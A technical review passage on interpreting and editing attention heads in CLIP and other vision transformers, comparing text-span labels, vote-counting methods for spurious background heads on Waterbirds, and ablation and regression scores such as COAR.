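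Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, tried to replace the human reader with language models. ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled examples, proposes one concept for a head's top five sentences. Three other models then judge whether each sentence fits the concept. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of sentences, from 0 to 5, that all three judge to fit. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences by hand and agreed closely with the models (Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

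In the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 21 of the 64 heads (32.8%) scored the full 5. The share was 25% in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 16.7% in its ViT-B/32. Even these shares are inflated, because a vague enough concept fits any sentence. Four of the 21 heads are labelled "Descriptive", "Descriptions" or "Visual". For one of them, L23H9, the top sentences in Gandelsman and colleagues' list describe a cathedral, a reptile, a seagull, a clover and space exploration.

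### Dependence on the pool and on the images

TEXTSPAN can describe a head only with the sentences in its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues built a pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general image characteristics, noticing patterns in the first results, and then asking for more examples of those patterns, such as colours and letters. The pool is therefore richest in the patterns the researchers had already noticed, and a head that follows some other property will still get a list of the closest sentences available. A second pool of 28,767 sentences, written for ImageNet's individual classes, preserved more accuracy when the lists were short, but the two pools gave similar results at 60 sentences per head.

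The descriptions depend on the images too, because variance on ImageNet need not match variance on another collection. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *From Weights to Concepts* and add that one label for a whole head is too coarse. Their method, SITH, uses no images. It applies singular value decomposition to a head's merged value-output matrix $W^{l,h}$, splitting it into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads along one direction and writes along the other, with a strength given by the singular value. SITH then describes each direction the head writes along as a weighted sum of a few related concepts from ConceptNet, a large public collection of everyday concepts.

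Some of the results fit and refine TEXTSPAN's labels. The strongest direction in the seasons head L22H7 is about winter. One direction in the geolocation head L21H11 combines ocean beaches, surf culture and San Diego, so a head whose list consists of countries and cities can also write something about water. Gentile and colleagues had a vision-language model rate how well the descriptions fit the best-matching images. The model rated SITH's descriptions above TEXTSPAN's, even when TEXTSPAN used ConceptNet as its pool, so a limited pool does not fully explain why TEXTSPAN's labels are coarse. However, the weights show only what a head can write. Whether it does so for a given image also depends on the attention weights and what the patches contain.

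### COMPALIGN for models without a text encoder

REPDECOMPOSE divides the output of DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT into contributions $c_1, \dots, c_N$, but without a text encoder nobody can compare these with sentences directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore train a linear map $f_i$ for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to the vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ that CLIP produces for the same image. Their method, COMPALIGN, minimises

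$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \right\rVert_F$$

The first term is the average cosine distance between the mapped total and CLIP's vector. The second penalises each map for departing from an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection), which preserves lengths and angles. Training takes at most one pass over ImageNet's validation images and needs no labels.

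The penalty protects the components' roles. Suppose a component varies mostly with shape and only slightly with texture. An unrestricted map could stretch the texture direction and shrink the shape direction if that brought the total closer to CLIP's, making the component look like a texture component. To prevent this, Balasubramanian and colleagues require that a map never reverse the order of two lengths. If $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_i(v)\rVert$ within a component and $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_j(v)\rVert$ between components.

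Very few maps satisfy these conditions. If $u$ and $v$ have equal length, each is at most as long as the other, so their images must also have equal length. A linear map with this property multiplies every length by one constant and preserves all angles. Applying the second condition with $u = v$ shows that the constant is the same for every component. Hence $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$ for some shared $k$, and the penalty sets $k$ to 1. Fixing $k$ does not affect the fit, because the cosine in the first term ignores overall length. In practice the maps are only nearly orthogonal, because training balances the penalty against the fit to CLIP.

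To compare COMPALIGN with simpler maps, the team used DeiT, which has its own ImageNet classifier. They first ran TEXTSPAN with DeiT's 1,000 class vectors as the pool, to name each component with ten classes without using CLIP. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TEXTSPAN again with CLIP's text vectors for the same 1,000 classes, and counted how many of each component's original ten classes were chosen again.

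| Maps | Names recovered | Cosine distance to CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One unrestricted map shared by all components | 8.0% | 0.23 |
| A separate map for each component, no penalty | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| COMPALIGN | 18.5% | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each component its own map, and the penalty adds three percentage points. Ten names drawn at random would match about 1% of the time, so COMPALIGN does far better than chance. Still, more than eight in ten of its names differ from those the model's own classifier gives. Some mismatches are close in meaning, but a COMPALIGN label is clearly less reliable than one obtained in CLIP itself.

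### A score instead of a label

In these models, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several components often share a feature and that one component may carry several. They therefore gave up assigning roles and scored every component for every feature. The user describes a feature with a few examples. For "location", they chose sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. CLIP's text encoder turns these words into vectors, and the method makes the vectors orthogonal to one another, giving $b_1, \dots, b_k$. The score of component $i$ for feature $p$ is

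$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\left(\langle f_i(c_i), b_j\rangle,\; \langle z, b_j\rangle\right), \qquad z = \sum_i f_i(c_i)$$

where the correlation runs over ImageNet's validation images. A component scores high on "location" if its output rises and falls along the location directions together with the output of the whole model.

As a check, the team also ranked the components by how strongly each one's similarity to a text such as "beach" correlates with CLIP's similarity to that text. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the two orderings, where 1 means identical order.

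| Model | Ranking components, average over seven features | Ranking components for "location" | Ranking features within a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.818 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.857 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.912 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.901 | 0.681 |

Location is one of the features on which the orderings agree most, which is useful for work on backgrounds. But the two measures are similar, because both correlate a component with a whole representation, and COMPALIGN has trained one of those representations to resemble the other. Their agreement shows that the ranking is stable, but not that the model uses the top components to make decisions.

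The score also doesn't depend on the size of a head's contribution, because multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another variable. A head with a small contribution that tracks "beach" accurately can therefore rank above one with a large but noisy contribution.

Basile and colleagues tested whether the score identifies useful heads. They kept only the 5% of heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 that scored highest for a task's class names, and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 73%, against 70% for the full model and 33% for randomly chosen heads. But heads chosen for their correlation with the whole output, without reference to the task, reached 71%. The feature directions made a clear difference mainly on digits, for example raising accuracy on MNIST from 74% to 84%. On most of the other datasets, a high score seems to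 reflect a head's general agreement with the output more than any special connection to the feature.

The rule for selecting components partly corrects for this. Balasubramanian and colleagues rank components for feature $p$ by the smallest gap between their score on $p$ and their score on any other feature:

$$\min_{p' \neq p}\left(s_{i,p} - s_{i,p'}\right)$$

If one head scores 0.8 on location and 0.75 on animals, and another scores 0.6 and 0.2, the rule ranks the second head higher because its gap is 0.4 rather than 0.05, even though it scores lower on location. In a retrieval test with a leopard-print handbag, components selected for "pattern" returned leopards, while those selected for "fabric" returned other glossy bags. The test compared images using the models' own vectors, not the mapped ones, so COMPALIGN did not create this specialisation. For Waterbirds, the team selected the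 ten components in each model that were most associated with location but not with birds.

### From describing places to misleading the classifier

A head's output affects the class decision only through its component along the class difference, $t_y - t_{\bar y}$. Removing a head because its sentences describe places therefore assumes that the decision uses what those sentences describe. For example, in a space with one axis for place and one for the kind of bird, the class difference might be (0.1, 0.9). A head whose output typically varies by 5 along the place axis would then move the margin between the classes by 0.5, while a head that varies by 1 along the bird axis would move it by 0.9. TEXTSPAN would find far more variance in the first head, although the second affects the decision more.

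The class difference changes with the task, so the same head can be harmful in one task and essential in another. The Country-211 dataset tests whether a model can name the country where a photograph was taken. When Madasu and colleagues disabled the location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on this dataset fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The labels correctly predicted which heads the task needed, but they could not have shown whether a location head is spurious, because that depends on whether the model should use location or ignore it.

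Evidence from language models also suggests that a head's label can predict how the model uses the head, provided the label is tested by intervention. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, ranked the heads of Mistral-7B by how much of their variance country names could explain, then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. With eight heads reversed, 0.8% of the total, the model did noticeably worse on quiz questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect, and reversing heads chosen by their average logit for country names reduced performance equally on both kinds of question. In this setting, though, the country's name is itself the model's answer, so the label is much more directly related to the output than "beach" is to "waterbird".

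On Waterbirds the inference works fairly well. Averaging out the heads that Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled as location heads raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%. Yet Yeo and colleagues found that the label "location head" can cover both heads that help CLIP recognise backgrounds and heads linked to its mistakes about birds. When they asked CLIP to classify the background instead of the bird, the head that contributed most was not the one they had linked to those mistakes. Disabling this background head sharply reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds, while disabling the heads linked to the mistakes reduced it much less and did little harm even when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background.

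Yeo and colleagues conclude that the heads linked to the mistakes encode the association between background and bird rather than the background itself. A list of place names cannot distinguish these heads from those that encode backgrounds, so someone who removes every head with such a list to eliminate the association may also erase the model's information about backgrounds. The distinction may not be general, because they found that the two sets of heads were identical for gender.

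When Yeo and colleagues measured which words in a caption best matched the association heads' output, both bird words and background words mattered. A rule that selects components strongly connected with location and only weakly with birds could therefore miss these heads.

Results on a second dataset confirm that a head's label is not enough to tell whether the head does harm. CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 animal classes, divided by background into an easy and a hard set. Yeo and colleagues removed heads hand-picked from TEXTSPAN's lists, and accuracy on the hard set fell in all three OpenCLIP models they tried, from 66.1% to 62.5% in the ViT-L/14. Those heads must have helped CLIP recognise the animals.

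## Separating class heads from spurious heads by comparing right and wrong answers

A TEXTSPAN label describes what a head writes on ordinary photographs, whether or not this leads to a mistake. Yeo and colleagues instead use images whose backgrounds suggest the wrong class. They compare the heads that contribute most to CLIP's answer when it is wrong with those that contribute most when it is right. They call the method Locate-Then-Correct because a second stage edits the heads found in the first. The work was released as a preprint in May 2025 and appeared at ICML 2026 as *Locate then Correct*, with an abstract that describes the same procedure and overall gain.

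### Counting votes

Locating the heads requires no training, and nobody has to interpret lists of sentences. On Waterbirds the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take images with labels for both the bird and the background, and keep only the conflicting groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land).
2. Have CLIP classify each bird, and separate the images it gets wrong from those it gets right.
3. For each image, compute every head's logit-difference score, which is how far the head pushes towards the predicted class and away from the other one. Count one vote for the head with the highest score.
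4. Within each of the two sets, divide each head's votes by the number of images, so that the shares add up to 1.
5. Subtract each head's share on the right answers from its share on the wrong answers. Heads whose difference exceeds a threshold are the spurious heads. Subtracting the other way round gives the class heads.

In symbols, with $V_{NW}$ and $V_{NC}$ for a head's vote share on wrongly and correctly classified conflicting images,

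$$\text{spurious: } V_{NW}^{l,h} - V_{NC}^{l,h} > \gamma, \qquad \text{class: } V_{NC}^{l,h} - V_{NW}^{l,h} > \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of heads that receive at least one vote in either set.

Here is an invented example with four heads:

| Head | Share of votes, wrong answers | Share of votes, right answers | Wrong minus right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (follows the bird's shape) | 10% | 50% | −40 points | Class head |
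| B (follows the background) | 60% | 10% | +50 points | Spurious head |
| C (seldom the strongest) | 5% | 10% | −5 points | Neither |
| D (follows the bird's colour) | 25% | 30% | −5 points | Neither |

All four heads receive votes, so the threshold is 1/4, or 25 points. Head D receives more than a quarter of the votes overall, but its shares on right and wrong answers are almost equal, so they nearly cancel in the subtraction. With a threshold of zero, C and D would both count as class heads because of a five-point difference that could easily be chance. Yeo and colleagues introduced the higher threshold to exclude such heads.

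The threshold depends on how many heads win at least one vote, so a few heads with only one or two votes lower it for every head. If 16 more heads each won a single vote among thousands of images, the vote shares would hardly change, but the threshold would fall from 25 points to 5. Larger samples contain more such heads, so they tend to produce a lower threshold. Yeo and colleagues did not tune the threshold, and they expect that tuning would improve the results.

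### Which class the score refers to

The preprint is inconsistent about which class the score in step 3 refers to. It uses the predicted class when defining the score but the true class when defining the subtraction, and it notes that the total is then negative on wrong answers. The two conventions are identical when CLIP is right but can give the vote to different heads when CLIP is wrong.

Suppose CLIP labels a waterbird on land "landbird", and heads A, B, C and D contribute −0.4, +0.7, +0.1 and +0.2 towards "landbird", a total of +0.6. If the heads are scored for the predicted class, the vote goes to B, which contributed most to the error. If they are scored for the true class, every sign flips and the vote goes to A, the only head that pushed towards "waterbird". B would then receive no votes for the errors it causes, so the subtraction could not identify it.

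The conventions agree if one divides each head's score by the total instead of voting. With true-class scores, B's share is −0.7 divided by −0.6, which equals 0.7 divided by 0.6 because the negative signs cancel. The preprint's argument for the subtraction uses this division. With one vote per image, however, only scores for the predicted class can identify the heads behind the errors, so the steps and the example above use those scores.

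### Assumptions behind the subtraction

Yeo and colleagues assume that the margin in favour of the true class is a sum of two parts and a small remainder:

$$\text{margin} = V_Y + a\,V_S + \epsilon$$

$V_Y$ is the combined contribution of the class heads, and $V_S$ is that of the spurious heads. The coefficient $a$ is +1 on matching images, where the background supports the true class, and −1 on conflicting images. The remainder $\epsilon$ covers the MLPs and all the heads that never win a vote.

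On a matching image, both parts push towards the true class, so a right answer could be due to either. On a conflicting image, they push in opposite directions. If the remainder is negligible, an error means that $V_S$ was larger than $V_Y$, and a right answer means the reverse. So spurious heads dominate the errors, provided the class heads always push towards the true class.

Yeo and colleagues tested whether the restriction to conflicting images matters by repeating the search on the full dataset. In the ViT-B/16, the full-dataset search misidentified the two kinds of head, so the correction strengthened what it should have weakened. Worst-group accuracy fell to 15%, from 49.7% for the unedited model, whereas using only conflicting images raised it to 73.3%. In the ViT-H/14, the restriction made a difference of only two points (71.3% against 69.3%). In the ViT-L/14, both searches found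 the same heads, though with smaller vote shares in the full dataset.

### Errors with other causes

The assumption fails if the bird itself is hard to recognise. A waterbird with a short beak and no visible feet may resemble a landbird, causing the class heads to contribute to the wrong prediction without any influence from the background. The method then counts this contribution as evidence that the heads are spurious.

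In the invented example, suppose that 40% of the errors come from such birds and that head A wins the vote on all of them. Its share on wrong answers rises from 10% to 46%, and head B's falls from 60% to 36%. The difference for B is now 26 points, barely above the threshold. The difference for A is only 4 points in the direction of a class head, so the procedure finds no class head. With more hard birds, A's difference would shift to the direction of a spurious head.

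Errors on matching images roughly indicate how common hard birds are, since the background cannot have misled the model there. In Gandelsman and colleagues' results, the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 misclassifies 5 to 7% of matching images, compared with 52% of landbirds on water and 34% of waterbirds on land. Hard birds probably cause errors on more than 5 to 7% of conflicting images, which lack the matching background that helps the model classify some of these birds correctly. Even so, the background seems to cause most of the errors on conflicting images. Yeo and colleagues define the set of misclassified matching images but don't use it to locate heads. A head that received many votes on this set would be a likely source of errors about the birds themselves.

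The ViT-L/14 results give some reason to suspect such a head. The full dataset has 4,795 images, of which 4,555 are matching. At the accuracies just given, the model would make about 370 errors on it, about 255 of them on matching images, and matching images would make up about 97% of its right answers. A head that only followed the background would push towards the true class on nearly all of those right answers and should receive many votes there, which would count against classifying it as spurious. Yet the full search identified the same spurious head, L23H14, so that head may contribute to errors about birds as well as errors caused by backgrounds.

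Attribution methods give different estimates of how much the background contributes to a model's errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two kinds of heatmap on misclassified Waterbirds images, using segmentation software to outline the background. The average attention on the background was 0.164 with CCI, the paper's own method, and 0.042 with heatmaps based on TEXTSPAN, which mostly highlighted the bird. Agarwal takes the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at diagnosing reliance on the background. This assumes that the background caused the errors, and without an independent measure of the cause, the comparison cannot show which heatmap is more accurate.

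### Heads that always favour one class

A head with a fixed preference for one class can also look spurious, even if it ignores the background, because the conflicting images are unbalanced. Yeo and colleagues had 240 of these images for locating heads. If their composition matches that of the original Waterbirds training set, which also has 240 conflicting images, 184 are landbirds on water and only 56 are waterbirds on land.

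With the group accuracies above, the ViT-L/14 would misclassify about 96 of the landbirds and 19 of the waterbirds. It would therefore answer "waterbird" in 84% of its errors but in only 30% of its correct classifications. Suppose a head adds the same large push towards "waterbird" to every image and wins the vote whenever CLIP predicts that class. The difference between its win rates on wrong and right answers would be 54 points, well above most thresholds, although its output never varies with the background.

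Counting votes separately for the two kinds of bird would reveal such a head, because it would look spurious for landbirds and like a class head for waterbirds. A head that follows the background should look spurious for both. The heads that Yeo and colleagues found cannot have a completely constant output, because mean ablation would leave a constant output unchanged, yet ablating them in the later editing experiments changed the model's accuracy. They could still partly favor one class.

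### One head with two roles

The procedure labels whole heads as either class or spurious, so it doesn't work well for a head that carries information about both the bird and the background. If such a head wins equally often on right and wrong answers, the two rates cancel in the subtraction and the procedure misses it. If it wins slightly more often on one kind of answer, it may pass the threshold and be treated in a way that suits only part of its output.

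In ViT-B/16, the main class head, L11H5, also gets a fairly large share of the votes on wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues contrast this with the larger models, where a single head gets up to 59% of the votes on either right or wrong answers, and the important heads for the two overlap less.

Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues found a similar difficulty in whole-image representations. In several pretrained representations of Waterbirds, spurious features were entangled with other features, so removing them was not straightforward even when they were fully known. The researchers trained a linear autoencoder, a network that re-encodes its input and reconstructs it, to separate the features that define the class from the spurious ones and the rest. Their result doesn't show how often individual heads are mixed, but separating the features in a mixed head would require dividing the head itself.

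### Labels and sample size

The method needs two labels for each image, the class and the background. The class label shows whether CLIP was right, and the background label shows whether the image belongs to a conflicting group. Yeo and colleagues call the labelled images a validation set, but it is as large and as imbalanced as the original Waterbirds training set. They therefore needed background labels for almost 4,800 images to obtain 240 usable ones.

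They report that 20% of the labels can be enough to find the best heads. That is about 960 labelled images, of which 48 are conflicting. About half of those 48 would be errors, so each error would change a head's vote share by roughly four percentage points. This sample is large enough to identify a head that takes more than half of the votes, but too small to distinguish between heads with similar shares.

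The share of labels needed also depends on the model. Accuracy after correction peaked with a small share of the labels in the ViT-L/14, a moderate share in the ViT-H/14 and most of them in the ViT-B/16. Yeo and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap in the Base model, where L11H5 scores highly as both a class head and a spurious head, so separating the two roles takes more images. The claim about 20% is therefore best read as a result for the Large model.

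Editing only the top head on each side avoids the need for a threshold, but it usually worked less well than editing every head above the threshold. The ViT-L/14 was the exception, because the threshold already left very few heads there. The list of class heads for the ViT-H/14 contains four heads. Three respond mainly to species names, and the fourth, L31H13, responds mostly to colours.

If the backgrounds are unlabelled, CLIP can predict them zero-shot. Using predicted background labels instead of true ones lowered the final worst-group accuracy of the ViT-B/16 from 73.3% to 61.8%, but the two larger models did slightly better with predicted labels. The procedure still needs the true bird labels to check whether CLIP classified each bird correctly.

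Predicting the background is risky because conflicting images are so rare. Suppose CLIP recognises 95% of backgrounds correctly, regardless of the bird. It would correctly label 228 of the 240 conflicting images, but it would also mislabel 228 of the 4,555 matching images as conflicting. Half of the images labelled as conflicting would then have backgrounds that support the true class. CLIP classifies most of the birds in these mislabelled images correctly, so background heads would receive some of the votes on right answers that are meant for class heads. A balanced set of images would largely avoid this problem.

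For CounterAnimal, Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads from Waterbirds, so they didn't need background labels for CounterAnimal to select those heads.

### Association heads and background heads

On Waterbirds, the procedure finds heads that push CLIP towards the wrong bird, but these are not necessarily the heads that represent the background. To find the background heads, Yeo and colleagues had CLIP name the background instead of the bird. They scored the heads along the difference between the two background texts and counted votes on all the images whose background CLIP named correctly, with no subtraction.

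In the ViT-B/16, the top spurious head for birds is L10H10, and the top head for naming the background is L11H6, as listed in an appendix table. The preprint's main text has L11H16 instead, which must be a misprint, because a Base model has only 12 heads in each layer. L10H10 and its counterparts in the larger models are the association heads mentioned earlier, and L11H6 and its counterparts are the background heads.

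Yeo and colleagues then looked at which words best matched each set of heads. They used a vision-language model to caption every image, describing the bird and its surroundings. They scored each caption by taking the inner product of its text vector with the summed output of the heads in the set. To divide this score among the caption's words, they used SHAP, a standard method for dividing a model's score among its inputs. After adjusting for caption length, they averaged the words' shares separately for bird words and background words.

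In both ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, the association heads scored 25 for one kind of word and 18 for the other. The class heads were much more one-sided, scoring 48 against 8 in ViT-B/16 and 35 against 7 in ViT-H/14. The lists of words that most often ranked first show which kind dominated. The table gives the top head of each type and, in brackets, how many of the ten leading words for all heads of that type were background words.

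| Model | Association head | Background head | Class head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | L10H10 (7 of 10) | L11H6 (10 of 10) | L11H5 (0 of 10) |
| ViT-L/14 | L23H14 (3 of 10) | L22H2 (10 of 10) | L23H2 (0 of 10) |
| ViT-H/14 | L30H11 (10 of 10) | L28H11 (10 of 10) | L31H2 (0 of 10) |

The background heads look similar across all three models, as do the class heads, but the association heads vary from model to model. Their leading words are mostly backgrounds in the Base model and mostly birds and body parts in the Large model. In the Huge model, all ten are backgrounds, and the list closely resembles the one for the background heads.

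TEXTSPAN's sentences are no better at separating the two types. In the ViT-B/16, the sentences for L10H10 describe a lake, farmland, a garden pond and a beach cove, and those for L11H6 describe the Namib Desert, the mountains of Alaska and the Florida Everglades. A reader would probably call both location heads. In the ViT-L/14, L22H2 has sentences about types of place, so a reader would pick it as the likely spurious head. The sentences for L23H14, which was spurious by the vote count, mention dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats.

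The ablations described earlier provide stronger evidence. Removing CLIP's association heads lowered its score only slightly, even on captions that name both bird and background, such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". If those heads had been CLIP's main source of information about either the bird or the background, the score on these captions should have dropped sharply.

One explanation is that the two types of head respond to the same part of the image but write in different directions. Given a picture of the sea, a background head would add a vector along the direction that separates "ocean" from "forest" in the space shared by images and text. An association head would add one along the direction that separates "waterbird" from "landbird". Removing the association head would then stop the water from moving the image's representation towards "waterbird", and CLIP could still recognise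 the water. This would also explain why the two searches find different heads, since one scores heads along the bird direction and the other along the background direction.

The same fact makes the difference between the two lists weaker evidence than it appears. The searches use different text directions and different images, and only one of them subtracts, so they could return different heads even if no head had a special role in linking backgrounds to birds. The ablation results do not have this weakness, but they allow another interpretation. Removing the association heads may barely affect CLIP because other heads carry the same information about birds and backgrounds. In that case, the association heads could encode birds and backgrounds separately and not the link between them. Yeo and colleagues report the association as a finding. They hypothesize that their method found it because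 the comparison brings out the causes of wrong predictions, and here the cause is that CLIP associates the background too strongly with the bird.

Waterbirds would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could keep the bird, replace the forest behind it with a lake, and record how much each head's contribution to the "waterbird" score changes. The change should be large for an association head and very small for a class head. Replacing the bird and keeping the background should produce the opposite pattern. Unlike the vote count, this test would not depend on which images CLIP gets wrong.

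## Scoring heads by removing them or by removing parts of the image

Vote counts and direct contributions come from an unaltered run of the network. Researchers can also test whether a head matters by disabling it and seeing how the model's answer changes. Or they can alter the photograph, for example by blanking out the lake, and check which heads make the model sensitive to the change. These scores include a head's influence through later layers, which direct contributions leave out. But they can be misleading when other heads make up for the missing one, or when disabling a head puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

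### Removing one head at a time

Leave-one-out ablation disables a single component and runs the image through the network again. The output to compare is usually the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the model is right. If $f(z)$ is the margin on image $z$ and $f(z, \{c\})$ is the margin with component $c$ disabled, the score is

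$$\mathrm{LOO}_c(z) = f(z) - f(z, \{c\})$$

A positive score means the component helped the model towards the right answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that testing every head takes as many evaluations as there are layers times heads. For a Large model, that means 384 extra runs per image, or about 1.8 million for the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Computing direct contributions takes only one run per image.

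A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. It measures how fast the margin changes when a component changes slightly, and one forward and one backward pass yield it for all components at once. Multiplying it by the change that the ablation would make, $\delta_c$, gives

$$\mathrm{LOO}_c(z) \approx -\nabla_c f(z) \cdot \delta_c$$

This is accurate if the margin varies linearly with the component. But disabling a head is a large change, and the softmax and other non-linear steps in later layers can respond very differently to large and small changes.

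Both scores fail when heads are redundant. Suppose heads A and B each detect the lake and add 1 to an internal signal, and a later layer passes on at most 1.

| Active heads | Signal | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The information about the lake reaches the output only through these two heads, but disabling either one alone does not change the output, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. The gradients are also zero, because slightly changing a signal of 2 does not affect what gets through.

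This makes low scores hard to interpret. One example comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025), which fine-tuned a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads on synthetic spectrograms, plots of sound frequency against time. Each plot contained a chirp, a tone that rises or falls in frequency, and the model had to estimate the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency. The plots also had titles, axis labels and colour bars, which were irrelevant to the task. Bahador set the query, key and value weights of one head at a time to zero and measured the increase in the model's squared error.

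Disabling a head in the first three layers raised the error by 0.11% on average, compared with 0.34% in layer 6. From maps of where each head attended, Bahador judged that some heads in the early layers responded only to text, edges or corners, and that some heads between layers 4 and 11 attended only to the chirp. Bahador notes that the early heads may have scored low because others could compensate for them. The study did not disable them together, so the low scores don't establish that the model detects the text labels without using them. The labels also didn't point to wrong answers, so the experiment could not show whether a head that responds to text leads to wrong predictions. Even the layer 6 effect is very small, as one would expect if no single head is essential.

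### Removing many components at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used a regression to score components by what happens when many are missing. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one image at a time:

1. Disable a random subset of the components, always the same fraction of the total, and record the margin.
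2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random subsets.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of components still active. Each component's coefficient is its score.

If $x_i$ is 1 when component $i$ is active and 0 when it is disabled, the fit is

$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( b + \sum_i w_i\, x_i^{(j)} - f^{(j)} \Big)^2$$

where $f^{(j)}$ is the margin in trial $j$ and $m$ is the number of trials.

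In the example with heads A and B, suppose each head is active in half of the trials. The signal always gets through when A is active, but only half of the time when A is disabled, because it then depends on B. The regression therefore gives A and B a score of 0.5 each. If each trial disables only 5% of components, B is almost always active when A is disabled, and A's score falls to 0.05. Random subsets reveal backup only to the extent that they disable heads that back each other up in the same trial.

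Shah and colleagues treated 82,944 individual rows of weight matrices as the components of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They ran 200,000 trials, setting 5% of the rows to zero in each. The number of rows matches the standard design, in which each of the 12 layers has 2,304 rows for queries, keys and values, 768 for the attention output and 3,840 for the MLP. A head has 192 query, key and value rows of its own, but each row of the output matrix combines all 12 heads. COAR's scores for this model therefore can't be read as scores for heads.

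To test the scores, Shah and colleagues disabled new random subsets of components and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. With 5% of a ResNet-50's 22,720 convolution filters disabled, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the alternatives. COAR also outperformed leave-one-out and gradient scores on the ImageNet ViT-B/16. With 3% of a CLIP ViT-B/16's components disabled, COAR's correlation was close to 0.7.

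The test favours COAR because it removes thousands of components at once, which is the situation COAR was fitted to. Leave-one-out is exact by definition for removing a single component. On the ResNet-50, COAR still outperformed leave-one-out with 20,000 trials instead of its usual 100,000. That is fewer than the 22,720 runs leave-one-out needs, so COAR's advantage does not come simply from more computation.

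Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, adapted COAR to whole heads. They studied ten models that answer questions about pictures by passing the output of an image encoder to a language model. Each model had to name the main object in 200 photographs that it was known to identify correctly. They disabled a head by replacing the keys and values it read from the image with averages, so it could no longer carry information specific to the photograph into the text.

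Removing single heads had little effect. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. A linear regression fitted to the results of disabling many heads at once explained, on average, more than 77% of the variance in the logit in each of the ten models. Information from the image passed through identifiable heads, but it was spread across too many of them for single removals to show it.

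Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking in two ways. They disabled every head and restored them in order of score until the logit was back to 80% of its normal level. They also started with the intact model and disabled heads in the same order until the logit fell below 20%. In both tests, the regression's ranking needed fewer heads than rankings by single removals or by attention to the image. But lowering the logit below 20% took many more heads than restoring it to 80%, and the gap grew with model size. If a misleading cue is carried the same way, a few heads may be enough to produce the error, and the remaining heads may still produce it after those few are removed.

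The heads in this experiment belong to the language model, not the image encoder, so the figures do not apply directly to CLIP. Similar backup also occurs among the blocks of image networks. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested networks that combine attention with Mamba blocks, another mechanism for moving information between positions. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block separately.

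Another approach learns a gate for every head, a number that scales the head's output, and adjusts all the gates together. Nam et al. used such gates on Llama 3 language models in *Causal Head Gating* and found that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A fixed score for each head averages over these differences, whether it comes from one removal or thousands.

### Edits based on COAR scores

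Shah and colleagues also used their scores to choose which components to disable permanently. The procedure, COAR-EDIT, takes a few target images on which the model should change and a few reference images on which it should not. For each component it compares the average score on the two sets:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(S_T)/|S_T| + \sigma_i^2(S_R)/|S_R|}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of component $i$'s scores over the target set $S_T$ or the reference set $S_R$. A strongly negative $\tau_i$ means the component hurts predictions on the target images much more than on the reference images. Disabling the components with the most negative values should correct the predictions on the target images without affecting the rest. Disabling those with the highest values should instead make the model worse on the target images.

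| Aim of the edit | Network | Components disabled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50 | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | ResNet-50 | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted blue square | ResNet-18 | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Ignore text added by software | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 | 51% | 89% |
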